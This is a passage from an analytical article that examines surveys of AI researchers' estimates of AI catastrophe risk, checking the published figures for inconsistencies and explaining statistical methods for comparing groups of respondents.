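Grace and colleagues also report how many people in each group gave extremely good and extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%. They describe those who had thought more about AI's impacts as "substantially less likely" to do so for extremely good outcomes and substantially more likely for extremely bad ones. The last column below shows how many people in each group could have done so, given the published medians, if both sets of results use the same groups.

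| Group and outcome | Share giving more than 10% | Published median | Share the median allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought more, extremely bad | 71% | 5% | At most 50% |
| Thought less, extremely bad | 34% | 5% | At most 50% |
| Thought more, extremely good | 41% | 15% | At least 50% |
| Thought less, extremely good | 68% | 10% | At most 50% |

Of the four published shares of respondents who answered more than 10%, only the 34% is compatible with its median. Among people who had thought more, a median of 5% means that at most half can have answered more than 10%, but the published share is 71%. Their median of 15% for an extremely good outcome means that at least half must have answered more than 10%, but the published share is 41%. Among those who had thought less, a median of 10% for an extremely good outcome means that at most half can have answered more than 10%, but the published share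 is 68%.

One of the three conflicts disappears if "more than 10%" includes answers of exactly 10%, which is how Grace and colleagues use "greater than 10%" elsewhere in the article. The 68% would then be possible, because a median of 10% means that at least half gave 10% or more. The two conflicts among people who had thought more would remain. A median of 5% cannot fit with 71% giving 10% or more, and a median of 15% cannot fit with only 41% doing so.

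The results would not strictly contradict each other if the medians used the rating about timing, since they would then describe different groups of people. But the percentages also conflict with the survey's overall result, which doesn't depend on either rating:

1. If 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome more than 10%, that is about 790 people.
2. If 34% of the 621 people who had thought less did so, that is about 211 more, for a total of 1,001.
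3. Among all 2,704 people who answered, 38% gave at least 10%, or about 1,028 people.
4. This leaves 27 people among the remaining 970, or about 3%.

It is very unlikely that 34% of those who had thought little and 71% of those who had thought a lot gave such answers, but only 3% of those in between. The mismatch is worse if "more than 10%" is meant literally, because the 1,028 includes everyone who answered exactly 10%, a common answer. Using the preprint's more precise overall figure, 37.8%, leaves about 21 people instead of 27.

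The percentages for extremely good outcomes pass the same check. They imply that 878 people in the two groups gave more than 10%. Because the overall median was 10%, at most 1,352 respondents could have given more than that. This leaves up to 474 of the remaining 970 respondents, which is a plausible share.

The percentages and medians also conflict on which group was more optimistic. Compared with people who had thought less about AI's impacts, a smaller percentage of those who had thought more gave an extremely good outcome a substantial chance, but their median probability for that outcome was higher. Quoting only one of these results would therefore be misleading.

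For now, the medians are more trustworthy because they are compatible with the overall results, unlike the percentages for extremely bad outcomes, though the medians could still be wrong. Grace and colleagues gave the same percentages and medians in the January 2024 preprint, so the conflict predates the October 2025 journal version. Its cause is unclear from the published figures, but anyone can recalculate both sets of results from the anonymized answers, which are on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research data.

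The conflict also affects an argument in the article about whether the risk estimates are too high. In an experiment by Karger and co-authors, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were lower by a factor of almost a million after seeing the odds of other unlikely events. If AI researchers' estimates were inflated in the same way, those with more practice in thinking about small probabilities should give lower ones. Grace and colleagues reply that people who had thought more about AI's impacts gave higher estimates, and in the preprint they cite the disputed percentages as evidence.

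The reply requires only that people who had thought more did not give much lower estimates, so it doesn't depend on those percentages. The medians support this. Both groups had a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, and for extinction the median was 9% among those who had thought more and 5% among the others. The reply is weaker in assuming that thinking about AI's social impacts gives people practice with small probabilities. A researcher could think about unemployment or misinformation for years without comparing a one-in-a-thousand risk with a one-in-a-million risk.

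### Three explanations for a real difference

If people who had thought more about AI's impacts really did give higher extinction estimates, one explanation is that they learned from doing so. They may have found the arguments for concern stronger, or the usual reassurances weaker, than they had expected. If so, their estimates may be better informed than other people's and deserve more weight.

Selection would produce the same difference even if no one had learned anything from thinking about AI's impacts. A researcher who already finds advanced AI alarming has more reason to read and talk about it than one who thinks the danger is negligible. Grace and colleagues mention both possibilities and say it is not clear how to interpret the result.

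A third explanation is the company respondents keep. Someone whose friends or colleagues work on AI safety will hear about the subject often, and may also adopt those people's estimates. Thought and concern would then be correlated even if neither caused the other.

All three explanations can fit exactly the same answers. The table applies the smallest gap calculated above, six points, to 1,000 imaginary researchers.

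| | Gave at least 10% to extinction | Gave less than 10% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought a lot or a great deal | 206 | 206 | 412 |
| Everyone else | 259 | 329 | 588 |
| Total | 465 | 535 | 1,000 |

If the 412 people had started with the same views as everyone else, about 181 of them would have given at least 10%. To produce the gap, thinking about the subject would have had to raise only about 25 more people's answers to that level.

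A slight tendency for worried researchers to think more about AI would also be enough to explain the difference between the groups. Among researchers who gave at least 10%, 44% had thought a lot about the subject, compared with 39% of those who gave less.

Shared company could produce the gap if, for example, 100 of the 1,000 belonged to a close-knit circle in which everyone had thought a lot about AI and 69 gave at least 10%. Among the other 900, thought and concern could be unrelated, with 44% giving at least 10% however much they had thought about AI. The size of the gap is therefore not evidence for any one of the three explanations over the others.

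### Field's survey of 111 experts

Asking respondents about specific ideas comes closer to measuring knowledge than asking how much they have thought about a topic. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts how well they knew certain concepts from AI safety research and compared their answers with their views on risk. The "P(doom)" in the title is informal shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Field reports agreement with statements rather than estimates of this probability.

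Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. Most of those invited had published machine-learning papers at NeurIPS. The rest included around 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the survey. To qualify, people needed either an accepted paper or at least a year of postgraduate experience in a machine-learning role.

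Academics made up 66.3% of the sample, people in industry 16.3%, AI safety researchers 9.3% and others 8.1%. These percentages match 57, 14, 8 and 7 people, a total of 86, so about 25 respondents probably did not give their occupation. The safety researchers' average answers are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that the averages come from only seven people.

Respondents rated their familiarity with each concept on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four of the concepts came from AI safety:

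- The alignment problem is how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests.
- Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors.
- Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.
- Coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

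The other four were ordinary machine learning concepts, ranging from the very general "machine learning algorithms" to the specialized "Markov random fields". Field took these mainly from university courses and took the safety concepts from reviews of the research literature.

This measure is more specific than AI Impacts' rating of past thought, because respondents had to consider particular ideas, but it is still a self-rating. Field did not ask respondents to define or apply the concepts, and did not include an invented term to catch people who claimed to know more than they did.

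| Safety concept | Know it well or a fair amount | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

In the abstract, Field reports that 21% of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% is the share who knew it well or a fair amount. Another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the term without knowing more, so more than 37% had heard of it.

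Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements. Field based these on common objections to concerns about AI risk, using the language model Claude to extract them from 42 interviews that Vael Gates conducted with AI researchers. 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. These views are compatible, since someone can take a danger seriously and still think that other people exaggerate it.

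People who knew the safety concepts better were generally more concerned. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none), so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. Even if all 111 people answered both questions, the 95% interval runs from about −0.40 to −0.05, so the relationship could be moderate or almost absent.

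Field also compared people who knew a concept well or fairly well with those who knew it less well. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. The first difference is clearer, although the 15% represents only three or four people. The second is 12 points, which could easily be chance in groups this small.

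The safety researchers may account for most of the −0.23 correlation. Their average response to the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. They were also much more familiar with the safety concepts. The published percentages would fit an average familiarity with instrumental convergence of 3.5 for safety researchers and 1.1 for everyone else, on a scale from 0 to 4. With those averages, including the seven or eight safety researchers would produce a correlation of about −0.2 even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among everyone else.

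This closely resembles the imaginary circle of 100 researchers. Most of Field's safety researchers had joined the same fellowship, so they had chosen to work on AI safety and had probably discussed it with one another. They may also have learned a lot there. A correlation that depends on them cannot separate these influences, but recalculating it without them would show whether familiarity and concern are correlated among ordinary AI researchers.

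### The two outlooks

Field concludes that experts cluster around two outlooks. People with the "AI as controllable tool" outlook expect future systems to have no goals of their own, believe people can turn them off, and think others overstate the risk of catastrophe. They also tend to know less about AI safety and to want advanced AI sooner. Those with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. They are more likely to know the safety concepts and to work on safety.

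The evidence for these outlooks is that experts who agree with one statement tend to agree with another. Field chose the five statements with the strongest correlations and linked each pair whose correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. These correlations show which beliefs go together, but not that experts fall into two separate camps. Height and weight are also correlated, but people do not divide into a tall, heavy group and a short, light one.

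On the same five-point scale, the averages for the three "tool" statements were 3.06, 3.13 and 2.76, all close to the midpoint of 3. This suggests that many respondents were somewhere in between, although two opposed camps of similar size could also produce such averages. Only the spread of individual answers could show which is the case.

The outlooks still suggest how thought and concern could be connected. Two researchers could know the same arguments and draw different conclusions because one imagines AI as a better search engine and the other as something closer to a new species. More reading would change the first researcher's estimate only if it also changed how that researcher imagined AI. Differences in outlook might also explain why familiarity with AI safety had no clear relationship with timelines in the 2019 survey, since someone can expect powerful tools soon without expecting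 them to be dangerous.

### The reading experiment

Field also ran a small experiment on whether learning changes people's views. Each respondent rated the nine statements, read a short, randomly assigned passage, and rated the statements again. Because of the random assignment, differences between the passages' effects could not be explained by worried people choosing to read about risk.

| Passage | Subject |
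|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | Why advanced AI might pursue the wrong goals |
| Bill Joy, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" | Dangers of several new technologies |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, "Situational Awareness" | A vivid scenario of rapid AI progress |
| A *WIRED* news article | Preventing malicious use of AI, with no mention of human-level AI or extinction |

Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was not statistically significant. The passages, including the *WIRED* article Field used for comparison, had similar effects. Readers rated Russell's argument the most convincing, but it did not clearly change more readers' views than the others did.

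These results don't support Field's suggestion that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, the passages about risk should have increased concern more than the news article did. Some respondents' comments also look more like disagreement than unfamiliarity. Several objected to extrapolating past trends, and one compared this to assuming that transistors could keep shrinking forever.

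But the experiment was too small to rule out learning. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage. A comparison of the three passages about technological danger with the news article would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 0.7 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a few minutes of reading. People who change their minds about AI may do so over months, after reading several sources and arguing with colleagues. Field acknowledges that the survey did not measure how opinions change over long periods.

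Field lists other limits, including the narrow choice of passages and objections and the possibility that people already interested in AI safety were more likely to respond. That could affect the correlations as well as the overall level of concern. If researchers who knew about AI safety and found it unconvincing were especially likely to ignore the survey, the correlation between familiarity and concern would be stronger among respondents than among AI researchers in general.

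### Separating the explanations

A larger experiment would be the best test of whether learning about the arguments changes researchers' views. It would need about 1,100 people in each of two groups to detect a rise from 44% to 50% in the share who give extinction at least a 10% chance. One group could read and discuss the strongest arguments on both sides over several weeks, while the other spent the same time on an unrelated subject. The reading would have to include good arguments against concern, or the experiment would test whether one-sided material is persuasive.

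Following the same people over time would help to distinguish learning from selection. People's concern should rise after they begin to think more about AI if learning is responsible, and before if selection is. Some researchers probably answered both the 2023 and the December 2024 surveys. If both questionnaires included the ratings, matching these people's answers would give an early indication of which change came first, but not for people whose thinking and concern both changed between the two surveys.

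Another test would be to study researchers who had to think about AI risk for reasons unrelated to their own views. For example, a university might require all its doctoral students to take a course on the subject, or a company might move a whole team to safety work. If these people became more concerned than similar colleagues elsewhere, selection could not explain the difference. However, the test would not separate the effect of what they learned from the influence of their new classmates or colleagues.

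Researchers could test whether shared company explains the difference by asking respondents how many of their friends and close colleagues work on AI safety. If respondents with the same number of such contacts gave similar extinction estimates regardless of how much they had thought about AI, shared company would be the likelier explanation. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who worry about AI may also seek out others who do.

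A knowledge test would measure familiarity better than either survey's self-ratings. It would not show whether learning about AI's impacts made researchers more concerned or concern led them to study the subject, because people who study a subject out of worry also learn about it. But it could show whether concerned researchers understand the counterarguments as well as the arguments they accept. If they knew only the case for concern, their higher estimates would deserve less extra weight, even if learning had produced them.

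## Testing a group difference with individual answers

With the individual answers, an analyst could check whether the 11-year regional gap comes from most respondents or from a minority with very late dates, and estimate its margin of error. The steps below use that gap as the main example, but would work equally well for differences by workplace, seniority or amount of thought.

### Checking the data

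The AI Impacts survey page links to the anonymized answers but does not list the variables in the file, so an analyst would first need to check which group labels it contains. Self-reported labels, such as region and workplace, are the most likely to be included. AI Impacts may have left out citations and PhD dates because they could identify some respondents when combined with region. The analyst would also need the file to show which framing and extinction question each person received.

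Adamczewski published another copy of the data with the code for his reanalysis of the survey. Earlier analyses required running notebooks by hand in a particular, undocumented order. He replaced them with a program that anyone can run, and AI Impacts plans to use it for future surveys. His copy may not include group labels because he studied only the timing questions.

Before testing anything new, the analyst should reproduce the published results: 1,714 HLMI answers, a 50% date of 2047, and regional groups of 624, 499, 414 and 72 people. Otherwise, a difference in data cleaning could look like a difference between groups. Small mismatches may come from the published figures themselves. Grace and colleagues report 1,714 HLMI answers in their text, but the two framings in their chart add up to 1,712 (875 and 837).

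### Choosing the comparison in advance

Someone who tries enough outcomes, groupings and tests will usually find a significant difference. To guard against this, the analyst should write down the outcome, the groups, the measure and the smallest difference that would matter before looking at the answers. For region, the plan might be to compare the 50% date for HLMI between people educated in Asia and everyone else, and to ignore any difference below 10% in the waiting time until that date.

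Grace and colleagues publicly preregistered their plans for the 2023 survey and its analysis on the Open Science Framework. Checking the article against those plans would show which group comparisons they added later. An added comparison may still be right, but its p-value is less convincing because readers cannot tell how many others the team tried.

The article already reports that respondents from Asia gave earlier dates. Testing that gap again in the same data can show its size and whether it holds under other methods, but independent confirmation requires new answers, such as those from the December 2024 survey. For a comparison that nobody has published, such as HLMI dates by research area, the analyst could explore half of the 2023 answers and save the other half for a single test.

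### Applying the exclusions

Grace and colleagues removed some answers that were incomplete or made no sense. An analyst who follows the same rules can't choose exclusions that happen to strengthen a result.

| Problem with the answer | Answers removed |
|---|---|
| The probability of reaching the milestone fell over time | 555 |
| The three probabilities added up to 100%, and the same person gave falling probabilities elsewhere | 117 |
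| No numerical probability | 21 |
| No numerical year | 95 |
| Incomplete | 568 |

The team removed 1,356 of the 17,793 answers about timing, or 7.6%, assuming no answer appears twice in this list. The rule about adding up to 100% is for answers that may reflect a misunderstanding. A respondent who gives HLMI a 20% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40 may mean exactly that, or may have thought the three numbers had to add up to 100%. The team assumed a misunderstanding only if the same person had also given impossible answers to another question.

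The analyst should count exclusions separately for each region. If the questions confused more people in one region than another, removing their answers could make the remaining groups less comparable. The article also reports the number of people who gave falling probabilities as 206 in one place and 196 in another, so the analyst should publish a new count.

Another cleaning rule affects late forecasts. When a question asked for a number of years and a respondent entered a number between 2000 and 3000, the team treated it as a calendar year and subtracted 2023. This is sensible for someone who typed 2033, but it would turn a real forecast of 2,500 years into 477 years.

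### Handling "never" and very late dates

The team counted "never" as 100 million years only in the 2023 survey. In 2022 they used the latest date that any other respondent gave, so a comparison of the two surveys should apply the same rule to both.

Grace and colleagues say their analysis was insensitive to the exact number used for "never". That makes sense for averaged curves, where any date so far away adds almost nothing to the probability of HLMI this century. The number matters much more when comparing average logarithms. If the typical wait is 24 years and 1% of a group answers "never", recording those answers as 100 million years lengthens the group's typical wait by 16%, compared with only 4% if they are recorded as 1,000 years.

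Adamczewski's summary of the raw answers suggests that "never" was rare for HLMI. Among the 875 people in the fixed-probabilities framing, the average number of years until a 90% chance was 457,000, which is what four answers of 100 million years would produce. The average for a 50% chance was about 1,300 years, and one such answer would have raised it above 114,000. So apparently nobody in this half of the sample said that HLMI would never reach a 50% chance of existing. "Never" answers therefore probably explain little of the regional gap, although very late dates still could.

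People in the fixed-years framing could not answer "never", but they could give 0% for all three periods. Someone who gives 0% for the next 40 years may expect HLMI in 2070 or not at all. The median probability for 40 years was 50%, so up to half of this group gave less than 50%. For those people, the 50% date falls after the last year they were asked about and depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The analyst can avoid relying on these dates by comparing the probabilities each region gave for 20 and 40 years, or by recording the dates only as "more than 40 years".

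### Comparing the groups

An analysis should first keep the framings separate to show whether the regional gap depends on the wording, even though random assignment makes an uneven mix of framings across regions unlikely. If respondents from Asia gave earlier dates only when asked for a number of years, the gap might come from how people answer that kind of question.

The gap in years should differ between framings even if region matters equally in both. Suppose respondents from Asia expect to wait 0.65 times as long as others in both framings. If the overall wait is 17 years in the fixed-probabilities framing, the regional waits would be about 13 years for Asia and 20 for others. If the overall wait is 34 years in the fixed-years framing, they would be about 26 and 40. The gap doubles from 7 years to 14, but the ratio stays the same. If the ratios in the survey data match, the analyst can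 combine all the answers in a model that includes framing as a predictor.

Ordinary averages are useless here. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was about 1,300 years and the median was 20, because a few enormous answers dominate the average. There are two common ways to limit their influence:

- A trimmed mean leaves out an equal share of the lowest and highest answers, often 20% at each end, and averages the rest. The result is in years, which makes it easy to understand.
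- An average of logarithms keeps every answer but shrinks the largest ones, and gives the difference as a ratio. Zero has no logarithm, so the analyst needs a rule for anyone who answered "0 years".

Trimming can also hide a real difference. If the regions differed only in their latest 10% of forecasts, their trimmed means would be identical. Reporting a few percentiles for each region, such as the 15th, 50th and 85th, would reveal the difference.

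The choice of measure can change the size of a result. Grace and colleagues used trimmed means to test the change between 2022 and 2023. For HLMI, the trimmed means moved by 12.5 years, close to the 13 years from the averaged curves. For FAOL, the trimmed means moved by 37.5 years (95% interval 13 to 62), while the averaged curves moved by 48. Part of that difference may be because the averaged curves include both framings, while the test covered only the fixed-probabilities framing.

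### Putting an interval around the gap

There is no simple formula for the margin of error of a gap between two averaged curves, but the analyst can estimate it by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the existing answers:

1. Draw 624 people at random from the Asian group, returning each one before the next draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Draw 985 people from the rest in the same way.
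2. Calculate the 50% date for each new group and the gap between them.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

If the interval excludes zero, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between the groups. The analyst should draw people rather than single answers, because each person's three answers are closely related and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. Drawing separately within each framing keeps the mix of framings constant.

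Adamczewski warns that casual readers may mistake such an interval for the range of opinion. With hundreds of people in each group, a survey can estimate the gap between averages quite precisely even when individuals disagree widely. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the middle 70% of answers for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI ranged from 7 to 50.

### Adjusting for other characteristics

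The analyst should put region, workplace, career stage and question framing in one regression, so that differences in workplace or career stage aren't mistaken for a regional gap. Adjusting for one characteristic at a time is less useful because they overlap; people in industry may also be younger, for instance.

Career stage is a problem because the published HLMI comparison by time in field includes only 208 of the 1,714 people who answered. Statistical software usually drops anyone with a missing value, so adding career stage could remove almost nine tenths of the sample. If respondents from Asia really expect to wait 0.65 times as long as others, the full sample should give an interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.72 for this ratio. With 208 people, the interval would be about 0.49 to 0.86, assuming the same regional mix and a standard deviation of 1 for the logarithm of the wait.

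The estimated gap could also change because the 208 people differ from the rest. The analyst should run the model on those 208 people twice, with and without career stage, to find out whether career stage explains any of the gap. The analyst can still use the full sample for an estimate adjusted for workplace and framing.

The main model should not adjust for how much respondents have thought about advanced AI. If studying in Asia affects how much people think about the subject, and this in turn affects their forecasts, the adjustment would remove part of the difference that the analyst wants to measure. A separate model can test that explanation, much as the 2019 regression did with familiarity with AI safety.

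### Correcting for the number of tests

An analyst might compare eight characteristics (region, workplace, time in field, citations, PhD date, gender and the two ratings of thought) on five outcomes, such as HLMI dates, FAOL dates and the probability of extinction. That makes 40 tests. If none of the characteristics had any effect and the tests were independent, an average of two would pass the 5% level by chance, and the probability of at least one false positive would be 87%. A report that mentioned only two such results would make them look like real group differences.

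To apply the Holm correction, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/40, or 0.00125. If it passes, the next one has to be below 0.05/39, and so on until one fails. The 2019 results would fail this correction. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict than Holm, which guards against even one false positive. It tries to ensure that, on average, no more than 5% of the results declared significant are false, so it suits a search for leads to follow up later.

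Grace and colleagues list 39 tests of change between 2022 and 2023 and do not mention a correction for multiple comparisons. Thirteen have p-values below 0.05, far more than the two expected by chance, so at least some of the changes are almost certainly real. After a Holm correction, only the change in HLMI dates remains significant. With Benjamini-Hochberg, six changes remain significant: those for HLMI, FAOL, AI researchers, retail salespeople, bestselling fiction and translating speech from subtitled films.

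Tests of group differences would not be fully independent because the same people answer several questions. The Holm correction is still valid, although it may be stricter than necessary. If the analyst named one main comparison in advance, such as HLMI dates by region, that test can keep the ordinary 5% level and the correction can apply to the rest.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski used the individual answers to study how choices in the analysis change the overall forecast. He did not compare groups of respondents, but some of his findings affect how a regional gap should be measured.

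| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, average of gamma curves (the original method) | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median of flexible curves (Adamczewski) | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

He made three changes to the calculation. He gave HLMI and FAOL equal weight because he considered them descriptions of nearly the same event. He replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three of a respondent's answers. Finally, he took the median probability for each year instead of the average.

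The type of curve made very little difference to the overall forecast, but gamma curves fit some individuals' answers badly. One respondent in the fixed-probabilities framing gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The worst fits in that framing missed the 10% or 90% answer but never the 50% answer, so a regional gap at 50% should be more reliable than one at 10% or 90%.

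Using the median made a large difference. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement, and says that averaging is also reasonable. An analyst comparing groups can learn something from using both. In the earlier example of two very unsure groups that differed only in their latest forecast, the averaged curves reached 50% almost eight years apart. The median curves would both reach it after 20 years, because the middle person's forecast is the same in each group.

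If the 11-year regional gap nearly disappeared with median curves, it would come mostly from a minority who gave unusual dates. If it stayed about the same, typical respondents in the two groups would disagree. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* invites anyone to use its code for their own analyses, so someone with the regional labels could build on it to run this comparison.

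Combining HLMI with FAOL is harder to justify for a group comparison, because a combined regional gap would not show whether people from different regions disagree about tasks (HLMI), occupations (FAOL) or both. Adamczewski combined them partly because readers tend to remember one headline date. Of 20 academic works citing the preprint, seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, and six of those gave only the HLMI date.

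### How much disagreement a group explains

A real gap between groups can still account for little of the disagreement among researchers. The usual measure is the share of variance (the spread of the answers) that group membership explains. For regions, 100% would mean that everyone within a region gave the same date, and 0% would mean that all regions had the same average.

Here is an illustration, not a result from the survey. Suppose 39% of respondents studied in Asia, they expect to wait 0.65 times as long for HLMI as everyone else, and the logarithm of the wait has a standard deviation of 1 within each group:

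1. The difference between the groups' average logarithms is ln(0.65), or −0.43.
2. The variance between groups is the square of this difference multiplied by the two groups' shares: 0.43² × 0.39 × 0.61, or about 0.044.
3. The variance within groups is 1, so region explains 0.044 / 1.044, or about 4% of the total.

The standard deviation of 1 is realistic, because the raw answers in the fixed-probabilities framing imply about 0.95 if their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve. The ratio of 0.65 is less certain. The waits of 17 and 28 years estimated earlier imply a ratio of 0.61, which would raise the share to about 6%.

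If region accounted for 4% of the variation in forecasts, it would be a poor guide to an individual respondent's forecast. A randomly chosen respondent from Asia would give an earlier date than a randomly chosen respondent from elsewhere about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if region made no difference.

Question wording matters more. The table shows the same calculation for the two framings, and for HLMI and FAOL, assuming half of the answers come from each version.

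| Comparison | Gap in 50% dates | Ratio of waits used | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and elsewhere | 11 years | 0.65 | 4% |
| Fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings | 17 years (17 and 34) | 0.50 | 11% |
| HLMI and FAOL | 69 years (24 and 93) | 0.26 | 31% |

The shares are rough because they treat the 50% dates of averaged curves as typical individual answers. Still, the framing effect is clearly larger than the regional gap, and the difference between HLMI and FAOL is several times larger than the framing effect. Researchers were randomly assigned to questions, so these effects cannot come from different kinds of people receiving different questions. If the team had asked only one version, the same group would have appeared to expect human-level AI decades earlier or later, depending on the version.

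The regional gap is still real, since people in every region received about the same mix of questions. But it is limited as evidence of deeply held beliefs, because many respondents probably had no firm date in mind before the survey and worked one out in response to the wording. Grace and colleagues say in the preprint that they gave both framings equal weight because they do not know which is more accurate.

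### Asking people for their reasons

Even a perfect regression would show only who disagrees, because the survey did not ask people how they arrived at their estimates. Respondents may also not know how far apart they are. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". If the 44% who answered "not much" were the people closest to the median of 20 years, their estimates would still range from about 11 to 36 years.

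Interviews can reveal reasons that a questionnaire misses. While designing the survey, the team asked test respondents to think aloud while answering the questions, as Grace explains in AI Impacts' FAQ. These interviews suggested two more possible causes of the gap between HLMI and FAOL, which the preprint mentions. People may imagine physical work when they think about occupations but not tasks. They may also read FAOL as requiring employers to adopt the machines, although the question is only about whether adoption would be feasible.

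The same kind of interview could help explain the regional gap. An interviewer could ask 20 people educated in Asia and 20 educated in North America, with similar jobs and experience, to answer the HLMI question aloud. If one group usually ignored robotics and the other treated it as the main obstacle, the next survey could ask about physical and mental tasks separately. Forty interviews would be too few to estimate how common each reason is, but enough to suggest survey questions.

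Researchers can also bring together people who already disagree, as the Forecasting Research Institute has done with forecasters concerned about AI and others who are skeptical. In such a study, it is useful to look for a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's mind. The best cruxes will be answered within a few years, so participants can learn who was right.

We can calculate the size of a crux. In this invented example, a worried researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will be able to run an entire research project without human help by 2030, and a skeptical researcher thinks the chance is 25%.

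| | Worried researcher's estimate of extinction risk | Skeptic's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30% | 2% | 28 points |
| If AI can do it by 2030 | 36% | 5% | 31 points |
| If it cannot | 21% | 1% | 20 points |

Both researchers would change their estimates after either success or failure. But success would widen the gap between their estimates by three points, and failure would leave most of it in place. Their disagreement must therefore depend mainly on something else, such as whether people could control an AI system that did research on its own. Asking a few questions like this could separate disagreements about how fast AI will improve from disagreements about what it will do afterwards.

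To measure how far discussion changes views, researchers should record each person's estimate privately before and after, and compare any change with that in similar people who did not take part. Private estimates reduce the pressure to agree, and the comparison group helps separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of the news. If the two sides understood each other's arguments well and their estimates barely changed, that would be stronger evidence against unfamiliarity as the main cause of their disagreement than Field's short reading experiment could provide.
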